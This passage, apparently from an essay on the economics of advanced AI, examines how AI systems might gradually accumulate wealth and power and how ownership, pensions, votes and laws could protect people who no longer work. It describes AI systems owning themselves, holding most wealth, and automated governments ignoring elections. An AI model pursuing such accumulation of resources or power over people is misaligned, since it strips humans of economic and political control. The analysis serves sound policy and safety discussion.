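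Wealth could also shift to AI systems slowly. Suppose they own 1 percent of all wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to people's grows by 10 percent a year because they save more or invest better. They would own half of all wealth after about 48 years. People might be much richer by then, but they would no longer make most of the important economic decisions.

### Ownership, votes and law

One reply is that people don't need to work if they own the machines. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing what it earns. If a public fund owned a tenth of all compute, and compute earned 95 percent of national income, the fund could pay each person 9.5 percent of average income. In an economy ten times as rich per person, that would almost equal today's average income.

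Hanson prefers insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs. The insurer would hold assets from around the world, because AI's profits might go to a few countries, leaving governments elsewhere with little to tax.

Both plans depend on people's right to own the machines and the income they produce. Smith's optimism about jobs also assumes that people own AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI systems could come to own themselves. This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Property might give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, but as they own more, less of AI's income goes to people.

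Retired people show that a group can keep its property and political influence without working. They live on pensions and savings, which other people rarely try to take away. Hanson again attributes this to fear of punishment. But younger workers also expect to grow old and need pensions, and many have parents who depend on them. AI systems would have neither of these reasons to protect people who no longer work.

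Votes can also protect people whose taxes the state doesn't need. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, partly because its institutions were already strong when it found the oil. This is encouraging, but the Norwegian state still needs people to run its ministries, police and army. A government that had automated all three would have much less reason to accept an election result it didn't like.

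Smith expects governments to stop AI from taking the energy and land people need, because societies rarely let most of their members starve. This is plausible while governments answer to their citizens. Automation could weaken this protection if it makes governments less dependent on citizens, as Drago and Laine fear.

Laws could preserve some of that dependence, for example by requiring human officers to command armed forces and human officials to approve important decisions. A country that was alone in adopting such rules might fall behind. On Binder's figures, a rival with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would have four times the production. Citizens have the most influence over these laws while a strike can still hurt the economy, but most of them may not feel any need for protection until later.
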